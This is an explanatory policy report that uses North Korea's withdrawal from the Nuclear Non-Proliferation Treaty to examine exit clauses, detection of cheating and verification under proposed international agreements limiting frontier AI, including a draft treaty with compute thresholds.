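# What North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty Teaches about Leaving an International AI Agreement

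## How did North Korea leave the NPT, and what AI agreement could a state leave?

Nearly every state without nuclear weapons has promised not to build them under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). The treaty entered into force in 1970 and has about 190 parties. North Korea is the only one that has announced it was leaving, which it did in January 2003. It tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

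People who draft agreements to limit advanced artificial intelligence (AI) cite North Korea's withdrawal when they write exit clauses. They worry that a state could join such an agreement, benefit from it, and then leave lawfully when leaving is most dangerous for everyone else. No agreement limiting frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day, is in force, so this report compares North Korea's historical record with draft texts, models and technical estimates for AI.

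### The NPT bargain and its exit clause

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Those states promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help others acquire them (Article I). All other members promise not to make or acquire them (Article II). In return, they keep a right to peaceful nuclear energy and to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and know-how (Article IV). Every party also promises to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament (Article VI).

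A promise not to build nuclear weapons would be hard to trust on its own, because a reactor used to generate electricity or train physicists can also make material for bombs. So Article III requires members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Safeguards are the accounting, seals, cameras and inspections the agency uses to check that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons. They apply to all nuclear material in the country's peaceful activities, whether at declared plants or anywhere else. A state must open talks on its safeguards agreement by the day it joins the treaty, and the agreement must enter into force within eighteen months.

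Article X(1) of the NPT allows a party to leave "if it decides that extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject matter have "jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". The party must notify all the other parties and the United Nations Security Council "three months in advance", and the notice must include "a statement of the extraordinary events" it relies on.

The words "if it decides" let the leaving state judge its own reasons, without approval from any other state or body. The events must relate to nuclear matters, so a dispute over fish or tariffs would not qualify, at least on paper. The Security Council receives the notice, but the article gives it no further task. The article also has no rule about the reactors, fuel and training that a state acquired while it was a member.

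The NPT's exit clause would be hard to fix. Under Article VIII, an amendment needs the approval of a majority of all parties, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every party then on the IAEA's Board of Governors. Even if approved, it binds only the states that ratify it. Anyone drafting an AI agreement with similar amendment rules should assume that the exit clause can't be changed later.

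### From accession to the first test

North Korea joined the NPT for reasons that had little to do with disarmament. Other governments were pressing it to sign by the mid-1980s, and Carrel-Billiard and Wing (2010) attribute its decision to the Soviet Union. North Korea had asked for two reactors, which the Soviet Union would apparently supply only to an NPT member. North Korea joined but never received the reactors.

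The dates below for North Korea's accession to the NPT and its safeguards agreement come from the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (DPRK is the Democratic People's Republic of Korea, the country's official name).

- **12 December 1985:** North Korea becomes a party to the NPT.
- **10 April 1992:** Its safeguards agreement with the IAEA enters into force.
- **March 1993:** It gives notice of withdrawal, after IAEA inspectors find signs of cheating.
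- **June 1993:** It suspends the withdrawal.
- **October 1994:** North Korea and the United States sign the Agreed Framework.
- **Late 2002:** The Agreed Framework collapses, and North Korea expels the inspectors.
- **January 2003:** It announces its exit from the NPT, counting most of the notice period as already served in 1993.
- **October 2006:** It tests a nuclear weapon for the first time.

States still disagree on whether the exit was valid.

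The eighteen months that Article III allows for a safeguards agreement ran out in mid-1987, and North Korea brought its agreement into force nearly five years late. Until then the IAEA had only a narrower arrangement from 1977, which covered two research facilities. North Korea was therefore a full member of the treaty for more than six years while the treaty's main check did not cover most of its nuclear programme. Its first nuclear test came forty-five months after it left the treaty, which is fifteen times the notice that Article X requires.

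For eight years, the Agreed Framework did much of what the NPT was supposed to do. North Korea's reactors used graphite to slow down neutrons. Reactors of this kind can run on natural uranium, so their owner can skip the difficult step of enriching it, and their spent fuel contains plutonium. A reprocessing plant separates the plutonium chemically, and a state with enough separated plutonium can make a bomb. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), North Korea agreed in 1994 to freeze and eventually dismantle its reactors and reprocessing facilities. It also agreed to help find a safe way to store the spent fuel from its small experimental reactor, and to dispose of that fuel without reprocessing it in North Korea. In return, the United States offered nuclear, energy, economic and diplomatic benefits. The IAEA would monitor the freeze, but would resume ordinary inspections at other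 sites only after the two sides had concluded a supply agreement.

This was a deal between two governments, outside the NPT. It kept the most dangerous facilities shut but postponed the full accounting that safeguards require. North Korea had only suspended its withdrawal in 1993 and never took back its notice.

### What exists for AI in December 2026

A state that wanted to walk out of an AI agreement today would find very little to walk out of.

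The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for AI incidents. Some have compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, who adds that it is unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. The two governments' announcements, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes one after the other, are nearly identical. Both speak of exchanging views on "risks and benefits". They differ mainly in what they call the technology: Beijing writes "AI", and the White House writes "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. (Researchers use superintelligence in a narrower sense, for AI substantially smarter than humans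 at all cognitive tasks. That is the sense that matters for the drafts discussed below.)

In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that in the dialogue the two sides would compare how they test models before release and communicate about serious incidents. There is no commitment to slow AI development (ChinaTechNews.com, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). The September summit had ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

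On 20 November, Bessent told an interviewer that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, had agreed in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. This was the nearest thing to a substantive limit. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent described the understanding as applying to launching major military operations. Laboratories in both countries can still train models as large as they can afford.

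Limits on chips do exist, but the United States imposes them alone. China never agreed to them, so it has no chip agreement to withdraw from. Bessent said in the same interview that the H200, a second-tier chip from the American company Nvidia, remained the most advanced one that China could buy under licence. Days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened the rules again to cover overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power.

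The Council of Europe, an organisation of European states concerned chiefly with human rights, has a convention on AI, which does not limit frontier training either.

### Training, chips and compute

A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers, which developers set through a process called training. A computer feeds the model a piece of text or other data, measures how far the output is from what the developers want, adjusts the numbers slightly, and repeats this many times. Researchers measure the size of a training run by its total number of arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations, or FLOP. "Compute" means the computing power used to train or run a model. More compute has generally meant a more capable model, although better methods also get more capability out of the same compute.

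AI chips are processors built for this arithmetic. The usual yardstick is Nvidia's H100, which can perform just under a quadrillion (10^15) operations per second in a number format common in training. Frontier developers link thousands of these chips in data centres.

Chips appeal to treaty drafters for the same reason that uranium did. Chips are expensive objects that few companies can make and an inspector can count, whereas anybody can copy a program or an idea at no cost.

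### The MIRI draft

The main detailed draft of an agreement with real limits comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote out a treaty article by article, with commentary and historical precedents. They think that superintelligence built with anything like present methods could well cause human extinction, and they want a halt that might last decades. Readers who find this overwrought can still use the text, because a much milder agreement would also need thresholds, inspectors and a way to respond when a member leaves. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and they call their numbers guesses.

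The agreement would be built around the United States and China, with other states joining them. The two countries are the first members of an Executive Council, which can admit others later and decides by consensus. Under the Council, a technical body with a role similar to the IAEA's tracks chips, monitors how their owners use them, and keeps a list of approved training techniques. Its director can change the numerical limits immediately if delay would be a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it, and any Council member can veto that approval.

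The limits themselves are short enough for a table.

| What a state or company does | Rule under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Trains a model with less than 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| Trains a model with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Must report the run beforehand, use approved techniques, and accept monitoring |
| Trains a model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Banned, apart from exceptions that the technical body authorises |
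| Further trains a model that predates the agreement, with more than 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Gathers chips with more capacity than 16 H100s | Must keep them in a declared, monitored site |

The middle band requires strict monitoring. The developer hands over its training code and gives inspectors supervised access to its data. American and Chinese inspectors must both be present at the facility, and both must approve the run in writing before it starts.

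The limit on chips and the limits on training support each other. Sixteen H100s together perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second, so the owner of a small unmonitored cluster could reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about a week. A run of 10^24 FLOP would take two years at full speed, or four at the half speed that Scher and colleagues assume when they estimate training costs. That is too slow to be practical for a cheat with one small cluster, but linking many such clusters would shorten the run, so the draft also forbids members to network unmonitored chips into anything larger.

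Better AI methods would gradually remove this protection. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years, a run that needs 10^24 FLOP today would need only about 1.1 × 10^23, and the same sixteen chips could finish it in under three months at full speed. They therefore propose restricting research into AI methods as well. This is by far the most intrusive part of their proposal, and they admit that they do not like it. Without this restriction, regulators would have to keep lowering the numbers in the table until the rules covered ordinary computers.

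The ban also sets its limit below the amount of compute that developers had already used to train models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 existing models above the 10^24 line. Many of these are public, and no treaty can recall them. North Korea had to produce its first bomb's worth of plutonium itself, whereas a state that left an AI agreement would begin with models that its former partners had agreed nobody should train again.

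The draft sets much shorter deadlines than the NPT. Members have 120 days after the agreement enters into force to find all their larger chip clusters, move them into declared sites and submit a register of them. They must then update the register at least every 90 days and announce any transfer of AI chips two weeks in advance. North Korea spent six years in the NPT with most of its programme out of view. A state could not easily do the same under this agreement unless the other members let it miss the deadlines, as NPT members did with North Korea.

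Besides helping inspectors, gathering the chips in a few known places makes them easier to switch off or destroy if their owner rushes to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues hope that the threat of losing the chips will deter anyone from trying. The draft calls such measures, which extend to sabotage and military force, Protective Actions.

The agreement's preamble openly follows the NPT's, and a footnote lists North Korea, as a former signatory, among the states that acquired nuclear weapons despite the treaty. The agreement also rewards membership in a similar way. Only members may own or operate the kinds of AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them, so a government that wants a serious AI industry has to join. This could attract many states, including some that want the chips but care little about the agreement's purpose, much as the Soviet offer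 of reactors attracted North Korea to the NPT.

Scher and colleagues describe adopting all this in stages that begin with confidence-building and transparency and end with the full treaty. The dialogue and incident channel of September 2026 would fit near the start of the first stage.

### Reasoning from one case

Researchers often draw on nuclear history when writing about AI governance. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that use nuclear precedents to draw lessons for AI and grouped them under four problems: how to govern a new technology in its early years, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety rules. The review has no separate category for how states leave agreements.

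The works in the survey describe several differences between AI and nuclear technology. AI is software, and it changes quickly. Private companies lead its development, whereas governments ran the early nuclear programmes. Governments also don't share a view of AI's danger as they did of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Citing Sastry and colleagues, Hatz also notes weaknesses in the comparison between chips and uranium. Chips emit no detectable radiation, and once the numbers that make up a trained model leak, anyone can copy them, a risk with no close nuclear counterpart. Other authors are more hopeful. Baker, whose study of nuclear verification Hatz also covers, argues that checking an AI treaty could become about as manageable as checking nuclear ones, provided that inspectors concentrate on hardware and researchers develop the methods in time.

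Hatz replies to critics of the analogy that it can be useful without a close resemblance. It supplies concepts, such as "breakout", the dash from permitted activity to a forbidden capability, which the MIRI draft borrows. It also makes bold proposals respectable and warns of what has failed before. This seems right, and North Korea's exit is useful mainly as a warning. It proves that a member can use a clause like Article X(1) on its way to the bomb, but it doesn't show how often members will do so or which different wording would have stopped North Korea.

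Two objections in Hatz's survey apply especially strongly here. Ord points out that history offers no direct counterfactuals, and Zaidi and Dafoe raise the problem of a sample of one. We cannot test what would have happened in 2003 if the treaty had required a year's notice instead of three months, or the return of equipment on leaving. About 190 other parties have stayed in the treaty under the same clause. A defender of Article X could argue that one announced exit in more than half a century is a good record, and that a treaty with a harder exit might have attracted fewer members, and the Korean case cannot refute this argument.

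North Korea's withdrawal is also an unusual case, because the country was poor and isolated and had little foreign trade for anyone to threaten. The exits that would matter most under the MIRI draft are those of the United States and China, which lead the world in AI and would hold the vetoes.

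## Does withdrawal come after cheating?

North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT twice, and both times it was already in trouble over its safeguards obligations. The evidence for the first round of cheating is physical, and North Korea has never credibly explained it. The evidence for the second round was thin in 2002 and looks stronger now, though it still doesn't support everything American officials said at the time.

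### The plutonium that didn't match

Once its safeguards agreement was in force, North Korea had to send the IAEA an initial report listing all its nuclear material and facilities. It submitted the report on 4 May 1992, declaring about 90 grams of plutonium that it said it had separated from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990. That was far too little for a weapon, which would need more than four kilograms according to the Carnegie Endowment (2003), an American think tank.

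Inspectors then took samples at the reprocessing plant in the Yongbyon nuclear complex. The plutonium in them could be dated because one isotope, plutonium-241, decays into americium at a known rate. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows when the plutonium was separated. Another isotope, plutonium-240, builds up the longer fuel stays in a reactor, and its share helps to tell one batch of fuel from another. *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (Peh and Park, 2026) reports that the results pointed to three separations between 1989 and 1991. It also cites an estimate by IAEA officials that North Korea had separated 7 to 14 kilograms of plutonium.

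The agency's public position was more cautious. Its director general, Hans Blix, told the Security Council in April 1993 that the analysis could not show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms (IAEA, 1993). But the waste that inspectors had sampled implied that there was plutonium they had not seen, and the plutonium they had seen also implied more waste. Blix compared the two to "two gloves which don't match" and said there should be another pair somewhere.

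Looking for the waste was more promising than looking for the plutonium itself. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. Seven to fourteen kilograms would leave 1,400 to 2,800 cubic metres, and the upper figure is more than an Olympic swimming pool holds. American satellite pictures showed two likely waste stores. North Korean officials had presented one to visitors as a single-storey building, but pictures from its construction showed a lower floor, since buried under landscaping. At the other site, workers had covered the ground with earth, removed the road and planted trees.

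North Korea said both places were military and refused access. Blix therefore asked for a special inspection on 9 February 1993. The safeguards agreement allows one when a state's information and routine inspections are not enough, but the agency had never used one for an undeclared site. Its Board called the access "essential and urgent" on 25 February. North Korea gave notice of withdrawal on 12 March, 31 days after Blix's request.

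The Board found North Korea in non-compliance only on 1 April, after the withdrawal notice period had begun. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) shows that the Board based this finding on North Korea's refusal of access and the agency's resulting inability to verify that no material had gone to weapons. The Board did not find that North Korea had diverted plutonium to a bomb. Refusing the inspection was itself a breach, and it also prevented the agency from proving a more serious one, such as diversion.

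### The enrichment dispute of 2002

The second accusation concerned uranium. Natural uranium is mostly uranium-238. Centrifuges can enrich it by raising the share of another isotope, uranium-235, slightly for most power reactors or greatly for a bomb. The NPT does not ban enrichment, but a member must declare it and may not do it for weapons.

In October 2002 James Kelly, a US assistant secretary of state, told officials in Pyongyang that the United States knew of a secret enrichment programme. The first official he met called this a fabrication. Kelly later said in a press briefing, transcribed as *Kelly Says U.S. Has Not Made Final Decision on N. Korea* (2002), that First Vice Foreign Minister Kang Sok Ju referred to the programme eight times the next day and "definitely admitted" it. Kelly said he had a verbatim account of Kang's words but did not intend to release it. He also said he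 had shown the North Koreans no evidence. But a month before the briefing, *North Korea Admits Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (Kerr 2002) had reported Kelly as saying that he confronted Kang with intelligence data.

North Korean officials gave a different account. According to Kerr (2002) in *KEDO Suspends Oil Shipments to North Korea*, they told the journalist Don Oberdorfer that Kang had said only that the country was "entitled to possess" nuclear weapons and anything more powerful. In another version, published by the Pacific Forum, Kang neither confirmed nor denied a programme and left Kelly to judge. Kelly's team insisted they had heard an admission.

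American officials also disagreed about when the programme began. Kerr's *North Korea's Uranium-Enrichment Efforts Shrouded in Mystery* collects statements that put the start anywhere from 1994 to about 2000, with most pointing to 1997–99. The date affects who broke faith first, because a 1994 start would mean that North Korea was already working around the Agreed Framework when it signed it.

Eight years later North Korea settled part of the argument by revealing a uranium enrichment plant. In November 2010 it took Siegfried Hecker, an American nuclear scientist, to Yongbyon. Hecker (2010) wrote in *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* that he saw a modern plant and was told it held 2,000 centrifuges. On all six of his earlier trips, officials had denied enriching uranium. They now said that they had begun building the plant in April 2009, well after leaving the treaty,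 so the plant doesn't prove a breach in 2002. But North Korea could not have built it from nothing in nineteen months. Hecker believed that North Korea had begun work on enrichment decades earlier and sped up through its dealings in the 1990s with A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who sold centrifuge technology abroad. Arms Control Today's *N. Korea Reveals Uranium-Enrichment Plant* noted that Pakistan's former president, Pervez Musharraf, wrote in his memoir that Khan supplied North Korea with centrifuges in 2000, when it was still a member of the treaty.

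North Korea was therefore probably acquiring enrichment equipment in secret before its second exit. The more alarming American claim, that in 2002 it was building a plant that could enrich enough uranium for two or more bombs a year, remains unproven.

Regardless of how this dispute is resolved, the IAEA had judged North Korea to be in non-compliance since 1993, and by January 2003 North Korea had still never allowed the agency to verify its 1992 report.

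### Caught, then out

The sequence in both cases was the same. North Korea broke its obligations, somebody found out, and it then announced that it was leaving. A demand for inspection puts a cheat in a corner. It can open the doors and be exposed, or refuse and commit a fresh violation. Withdrawal offers a way out, because North Korea's safeguards agreement was to stay in force only while it belonged to the NPT. Once it was out, further plutonium work would break no treaty promise, at least in its own telling, and inspectors would have to ask for what they could previously demand. (Whether a state still answers for what it did as a member is a separate legal question.)

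Hiding a violation was probably not North Korea's only motive. Peh and Park think that in 1993 it wanted to create a crisis and bring the United States to the table. This worked, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect. North Korea may also have felt threatened, because the United States and South Korea had just resumed a large joint military exercise. It had another possible motive for withdrawing in 2003, because the international consortium that supplied it with fuel oil under the Agreed Framework had cut off deliveries in late 2002.

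### Did the treaty do its work?

Peh and Park argue that critics who call North Korea the NPT's great failure judge the treaty by the wrong standard. The treaty and the IAEA can detect violations but have no power to enforce compliance. They screen states for risk, starting with which ones join and what inspections they accept, then monitor their nuclear activities and check their declarations. Judged on detection, the system worked. The IAEA produced technical findings that other governments could trust, and the Security Council based its 1993 call for compliance on those findings rather than on any one country's intelligence. The United States then negotiated the Agreed Framework, which slowed the programme.

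This is half right. The laboratory work of 1992 was impressive, and without it the United States would have had only its own accusation. However, the inspectors knew where to look because of American satellite images. After 1994, the Agreed Framework confined the agency to the frozen sites, and Peh and Park acknowledge that it missed the enrichment programme for that reason. They also describe the 1992 findings as definitive proof of deception, which goes further than Blix did. The first inconsistencies also appeared early, in July 1992, fourteen years before the first nuclear test. An agreement on AI could detect cheating just as well but leave its members far less time to act.

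Defenders of the NPT also argue that no country has ever built a bomb while it was a member. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea tested its first device after leaving. But the claim depends on several things nobody can be sure of.

North Korea may have built nuclear weapons while it was still a member of the treaty. Arms Control Today's *Intelligence Agencies Clarify North Korea's Nuclear Capabilities* reports that the CIA told the US Senate in August 2003 that North Korea "has produced one or two simple fission-type nuclear weapons", and that a 2001 intelligence estimate traced the same conclusion back to the mid-1990s. But the agencies were not consistent. In January 2003 the CIA had said only that North Korea had probably produced enough plutonium for one or two weapons, a change of wording that the Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book* also notes.

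The claim depends on the law too. Governments that regard the withdrawal as invalid must conclude that a member tested a bomb in 2006.

Even if it is true that no member has built a bomb, the claim makes the treaty look more effective than it was. Hecker reports that the plutonium for North Korea's 2006 test came from fuel rods that had been in storage since 1994. North Korea had irradiated the rods in its reactor while it was a member, and they then sat under IAEA monitoring for eight years. It took the last steps toward a bomb only when it was leaving. The treaty seems to have changed where in the process North Korea paused, which is worth something, but much less than the claim suggests.

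### What an AI cheat could hide

A member of an AI agreement like the MIRI draft could cheat with hidden chips, hidden training runs or hidden research.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, start from an estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre with the computing capacity of about 10,000 H100 chips, because its cooling equipment looks unusual for a building of its size. A data centre with the capacity of 1,000 H100s has cooling units like those of a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. If a state is trying to hide the site, Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out that even one with the capacity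 of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s could go undetected.

That leaves a wide gap between the MIRI draft's limit of 16 undeclared H100s and the smallest site visible from above. A concealed site with 1,000 H100s, running at half speed, would reach the draft's threshold for banned training, 10^24 FLOP, in about 23 days.

Power use might reveal a larger site, since one with 100,000 H100s draws about 130 megawatts. But Scher and Thiergart (2025) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that naval reactors produce power on that scale, so a determined state could generate it off the grid. Baker and colleagues (2025) write in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that inspectors would also struggle with data centres that are underwater or have very good security.

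Research is even harder to find. Aaron Scher, who led the writing of the MIRI draft, takes up the problem in a later paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026). He cites a finding that about half of the innovations behind two leading models needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop, and he knows of no method that could find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a cheater would have to test them at scale. Perhaps only tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, and any of them might talk. Scher puts whistleblowers at the top of his list of ways to find covert projects, with rewards and asylum for their families. He also points to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets members demand a short-notice inspection anywhere that the inspected country cannot refuse, though no member has ever demanded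 one.

AI has no close equivalent of the nuclear waste. Training produces heat while it lasts, but a finished model contains nothing that reveals its age, as americium does in plutonium. Scher suggests testing declared developers' models for gains in ability that their declared work cannot explain. This resembles Blix's gloves, but it works only if the cheat puts the model where inspectors can test it.

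A cheating state would have good reasons to stay in the agreement as long as possible. Under the MIRI draft, a state that left would lose access to new AI chips and might face sabotage or an attack. While it stays, its rivals hold back their own AI development. Better AI methods would also let its hidden chips do more each year, unless the ban on research worked. Its biggest advantage would be that its largest data centres were already built, at declared sites. It could work out its methods in secret on a few chips, then leave and run them on the many declared ones, which would be the equivalent of North Korea's stored fuel rods. A state that could do all of this in secret would not need to leave.

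### The honest exit

A state can also leave an agreement it has complied with. Koopmanschap and Barten note that as the compute needed for dangerous AI falls, more actors can build it. If a country outside the agreement is getting close to building it and the members can't agree to stop it, a member that has obeyed every rule might decide to race rather than wait. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, citing threats from states outside it.

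An honest state's withdrawal notice would read much like a cheating state's, since both must name extraordinary events. In 1993, North Korea blamed American nuclear threats and a biased IAEA. How a state treats inspectors after giving notice is more informative. An honest state has something to gain from letting them confirm that it has kept the rules. Four days after its notice, North Korea said it could not receive inspectors, although its safeguards agreement was still in force.

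### How suspicious is a notice of withdrawal?

Bayes' theorem gives a way to work this out. It says that the odds of cheating after some piece of evidence equal the odds beforehand, multiplied by how much likelier the evidence is from a cheat than from an honest state:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(notice | cheating) / P(notice | honest)

Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of members are cheating seriously, so the odds that any given member is doing so are 1 to 19. Suppose also that in any year a cheater has a 20% chance of giving notice of withdrawal and an honest member has a 1% chance. Because a cheater is 20 times as likely to give notice, the odds that a member who gives notice is cheating are 20 to 19, a probability of about 51%.

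Now suppose an outsider is visibly catching up, and the chance that an honest member leaves rises to 10%. A cheat is then only twice as likely as an honest member to give notice, and the probability that a member giving notice has cheated is about 10%. Suppose the other members then ask for an immediate inspection, and 90% of departing cheats would refuse, as would 30% of honest leavers, who have military secrets to protect.

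| Circumstances | Notice alone | Notice, then inspection refused | Notice, then inspection accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outsider close behind | 51% | 76% | 13% |
| Outsider visibly catching up | 10% | 24% | 1.5% |

*Illustrative probability that the departing state was cheating*

The same withdrawal notice can deserve very different amounts of suspicion. Treating every withdrawal as an admission of cheating would be a mistake, and a dangerous one if it led to an attack on a state that had not cheated.

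The nuclear record gives some evidence about the real values. Most states that came under serious suspicion did not leave. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme as a member before 1991, the IAEA found Iran in non-compliance in 2005, and inspectors found uranium particles at an undeclared site in Syria. None of these countries has announced a withdrawal, so the chance that a cheating state gives notice in a given year may be well below 20%. No honest state has left either. Japan and South Korea stayed in the NPT even after North Korea had left and tested a nuclear weapon. But the United States had promised them nuclear protection, and it is hard to see what promise would reassure a state that expects an outsider's superintelligence to kill everyone. Honest exits could therefore be much more common under an AI agreement.

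The record contains only one departing state, North Korea, and it cheated first. Its two withdrawal announcements count as one case because the same government made both and the same unexplained plutonium lay behind them. If we start by assuming that every possible share of departing states that cheated first is equally likely, this one case puts the chance that the next departing state will have cheated at two in three. The 90% range for the underlying share is 22% to 97%. The record also excludes any NPT member that has cheated without being caught and stayed in the treaty.

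## What can outsiders still see once inspectors are gone?

North Korea ended monitoring before it withdrew from the NPT. The last inspectors left on 31 December 2002, and the government announced its withdrawal on 10 January 2003. For those ten days, North Korea was undisputedly still bound by the treaty, but nobody could check whether it was complying. Governments that reject its shortened notice period would say this gap lasted until at least April.

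### December 2002

Since 1994 the IAEA had kept inspectors at Yongbyon continuously to monitor the frozen facilities. They did much of this monitoring with seals and cameras. Nobody can open a sealed door or container without cutting the seal, and a camera records who was there. Once inspectors have measured and sealed some material, they don't need to measure it again as long as the seal stays intact. The agency calls this "continuity of knowledge".

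The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002) describes how North Korea ended the agency's monitoring. On 12 December the government wrote that it was restarting its facilities to generate electricity, and asked the agency to remove its seals and cameras. Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's director general, proposed a meeting of technical experts. North Korea refused, and on 21 December its staff began cutting seals and disabling cameras at the reactor. The next day they did the same at the pond that held more than 8,000 spent fuel rods, and by 24 December they had done so at the fuel fabrication and reprocessing plants. On 27 December North Korea told the agency that its inspectors' mission had "automatically come to its end". ElBaradei replied that the safeguards agreement still required their presence, and North Korean officials said they would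 not answer him.

Only two inspectors remained by then. They brought the cut seals home with them, according to the IAEA.

On the day the inspectors left, outsiders still knew where the fuel rods were. The BBC's *North Korea's Intelligence* (2003) puts the plutonium in them at 25 to 30 kilograms, enough for five or six bombs. North Korea later said it had started reprocessing the rods in January.

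### Steam, smoke and an empty pond

The reactor was the easiest thing to follow from outside because it has to release its heat. A steam plume over the cooling tower showed that it was running again by 1 March 2003, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *March 2003 Satellite Photos of Yongbyon Facilities* (2003). The plume could not show whether North Korea wanted electricity, as it said, or only plutonium.

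The same pictures showed no obvious activity at the reprocessing plant, but the evidence about reprocessing remained unclear for a year. American satellites recorded movement between the storage pond and the plant. Another photograph showed smoke, but a South Korean official said there were no chemical traces or heat signatures (Cooney, *Spy photo shows North Korea may be reprocessing fuel rods*). Reprocessing also releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that stays trapped in spent fuel until workers break the rods open. American officials reportedly measured some, but they believed it had not come from Yongbyon and suspected a second, secret plant (PBS (2003) relays the story from *The New York Times*). Even a firm detection would not have shown how many rods North Korea had processed, and the BBC article raised the possibility that North Korea might release the gas on purpose to make others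 believe it had a bomb.

North Korea's own statements didn't help outsiders. In April 2003 its officials said they had reprocessed all the rods, a claim few people believed, according to the Congressional Research Service (2004), the research arm of the US Congress. The officials later said they were only moving towards reprocessing them.

In January 2004 North Korea let Hecker and several other Americans into Yongbyon on an unofficial visit. They found the spent fuel pond empty. Their hosts showed them some plutonium and said that they had reprocessed all the fuel between January and June 2003, but the visitors could not confirm this, the Arms Control Association reported. Hecker also saw no convincing evidence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *N. Korea Limited Nuclear Survey*, that North Korea could turn the plutonium into a nuclear device, but the country tested one in October 2006.

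Outsiders could tell that the reactor was running, and they learned that the rods were gone when North Korea chose to show them. They had no reliable way to learn how much plutonium it had separated or how far its weapon designers had got. The IAEA drew no conclusions about the programme during these years. When its inspectors returned in July 2007, under a deal reached in six-country talks, they found that North Korea had altered the inside of the reprocessing plant. According to the IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea (DPRK)* (2007), the changes included a line for converting plutonium oxide into metal and casting it, which are steps towards a bomb core.

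The inspectors' short second stay ended on 16 April 2009, after North Korea stopped all cooperation. North Korea tested another weapon 39 days later and said it was reprocessing spent fuel again. A satellite image from late May showed no steam or smoke at the plant, and nobody had detected krypton, a gas that reprocessing releases. Zhang (2009), in *Is North Korea's reprocessing facility operating?*, argued that North Korea was probably telling the truth. He estimated that the krypton would be hard to detect more than 200 kilometres away, and that separating plutonium produces too little steam for a commercial satellite to detect reliably. If he was right, the lack of signals detected from outside was almost no evidence that the plant was idle.

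### Enrichment is harder to see

A centrifuge plant is hard to detect from outside because it has no cooling tower like a reactor's and gives off no telltale gas like krypton-85. Satellite pictures from mid-2009 onward showed workers replacing the roof of a disused fuel plant at Yongbyon, according to 38 North's *Major Development* (2013). That building became the enrichment plant whose size and sophistication "stunned" Hecker in November 2010. North Korea had announced successful enrichment experiments in September 2009. *North Korea from 30000 feet* points out that the Yongbyon building could not have been ready by then, so the experiments must have taken place elsewhere.

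The IAEA has had no inspectors in North Korea since 2009 and works mainly from satellite images and open sources, but it can still find a good deal. In April 2026 an American think tank noticed that a new building at Yongbyon had generators, fuel tanks and cooling units, and might be an enrichment plant. The agency confirmed in August that it was, by matching satellite images with North Korean state media photographs of a visit by Kim Jong Un. The photographs showed centrifuges on both floors, and the building has room for up to 28 cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges, according to ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA* (2026). Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korea Builds New Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Facility, IAEA Says* also reported signs that enrichment had begun in January in an annex at Kangson, near Pyongyang.

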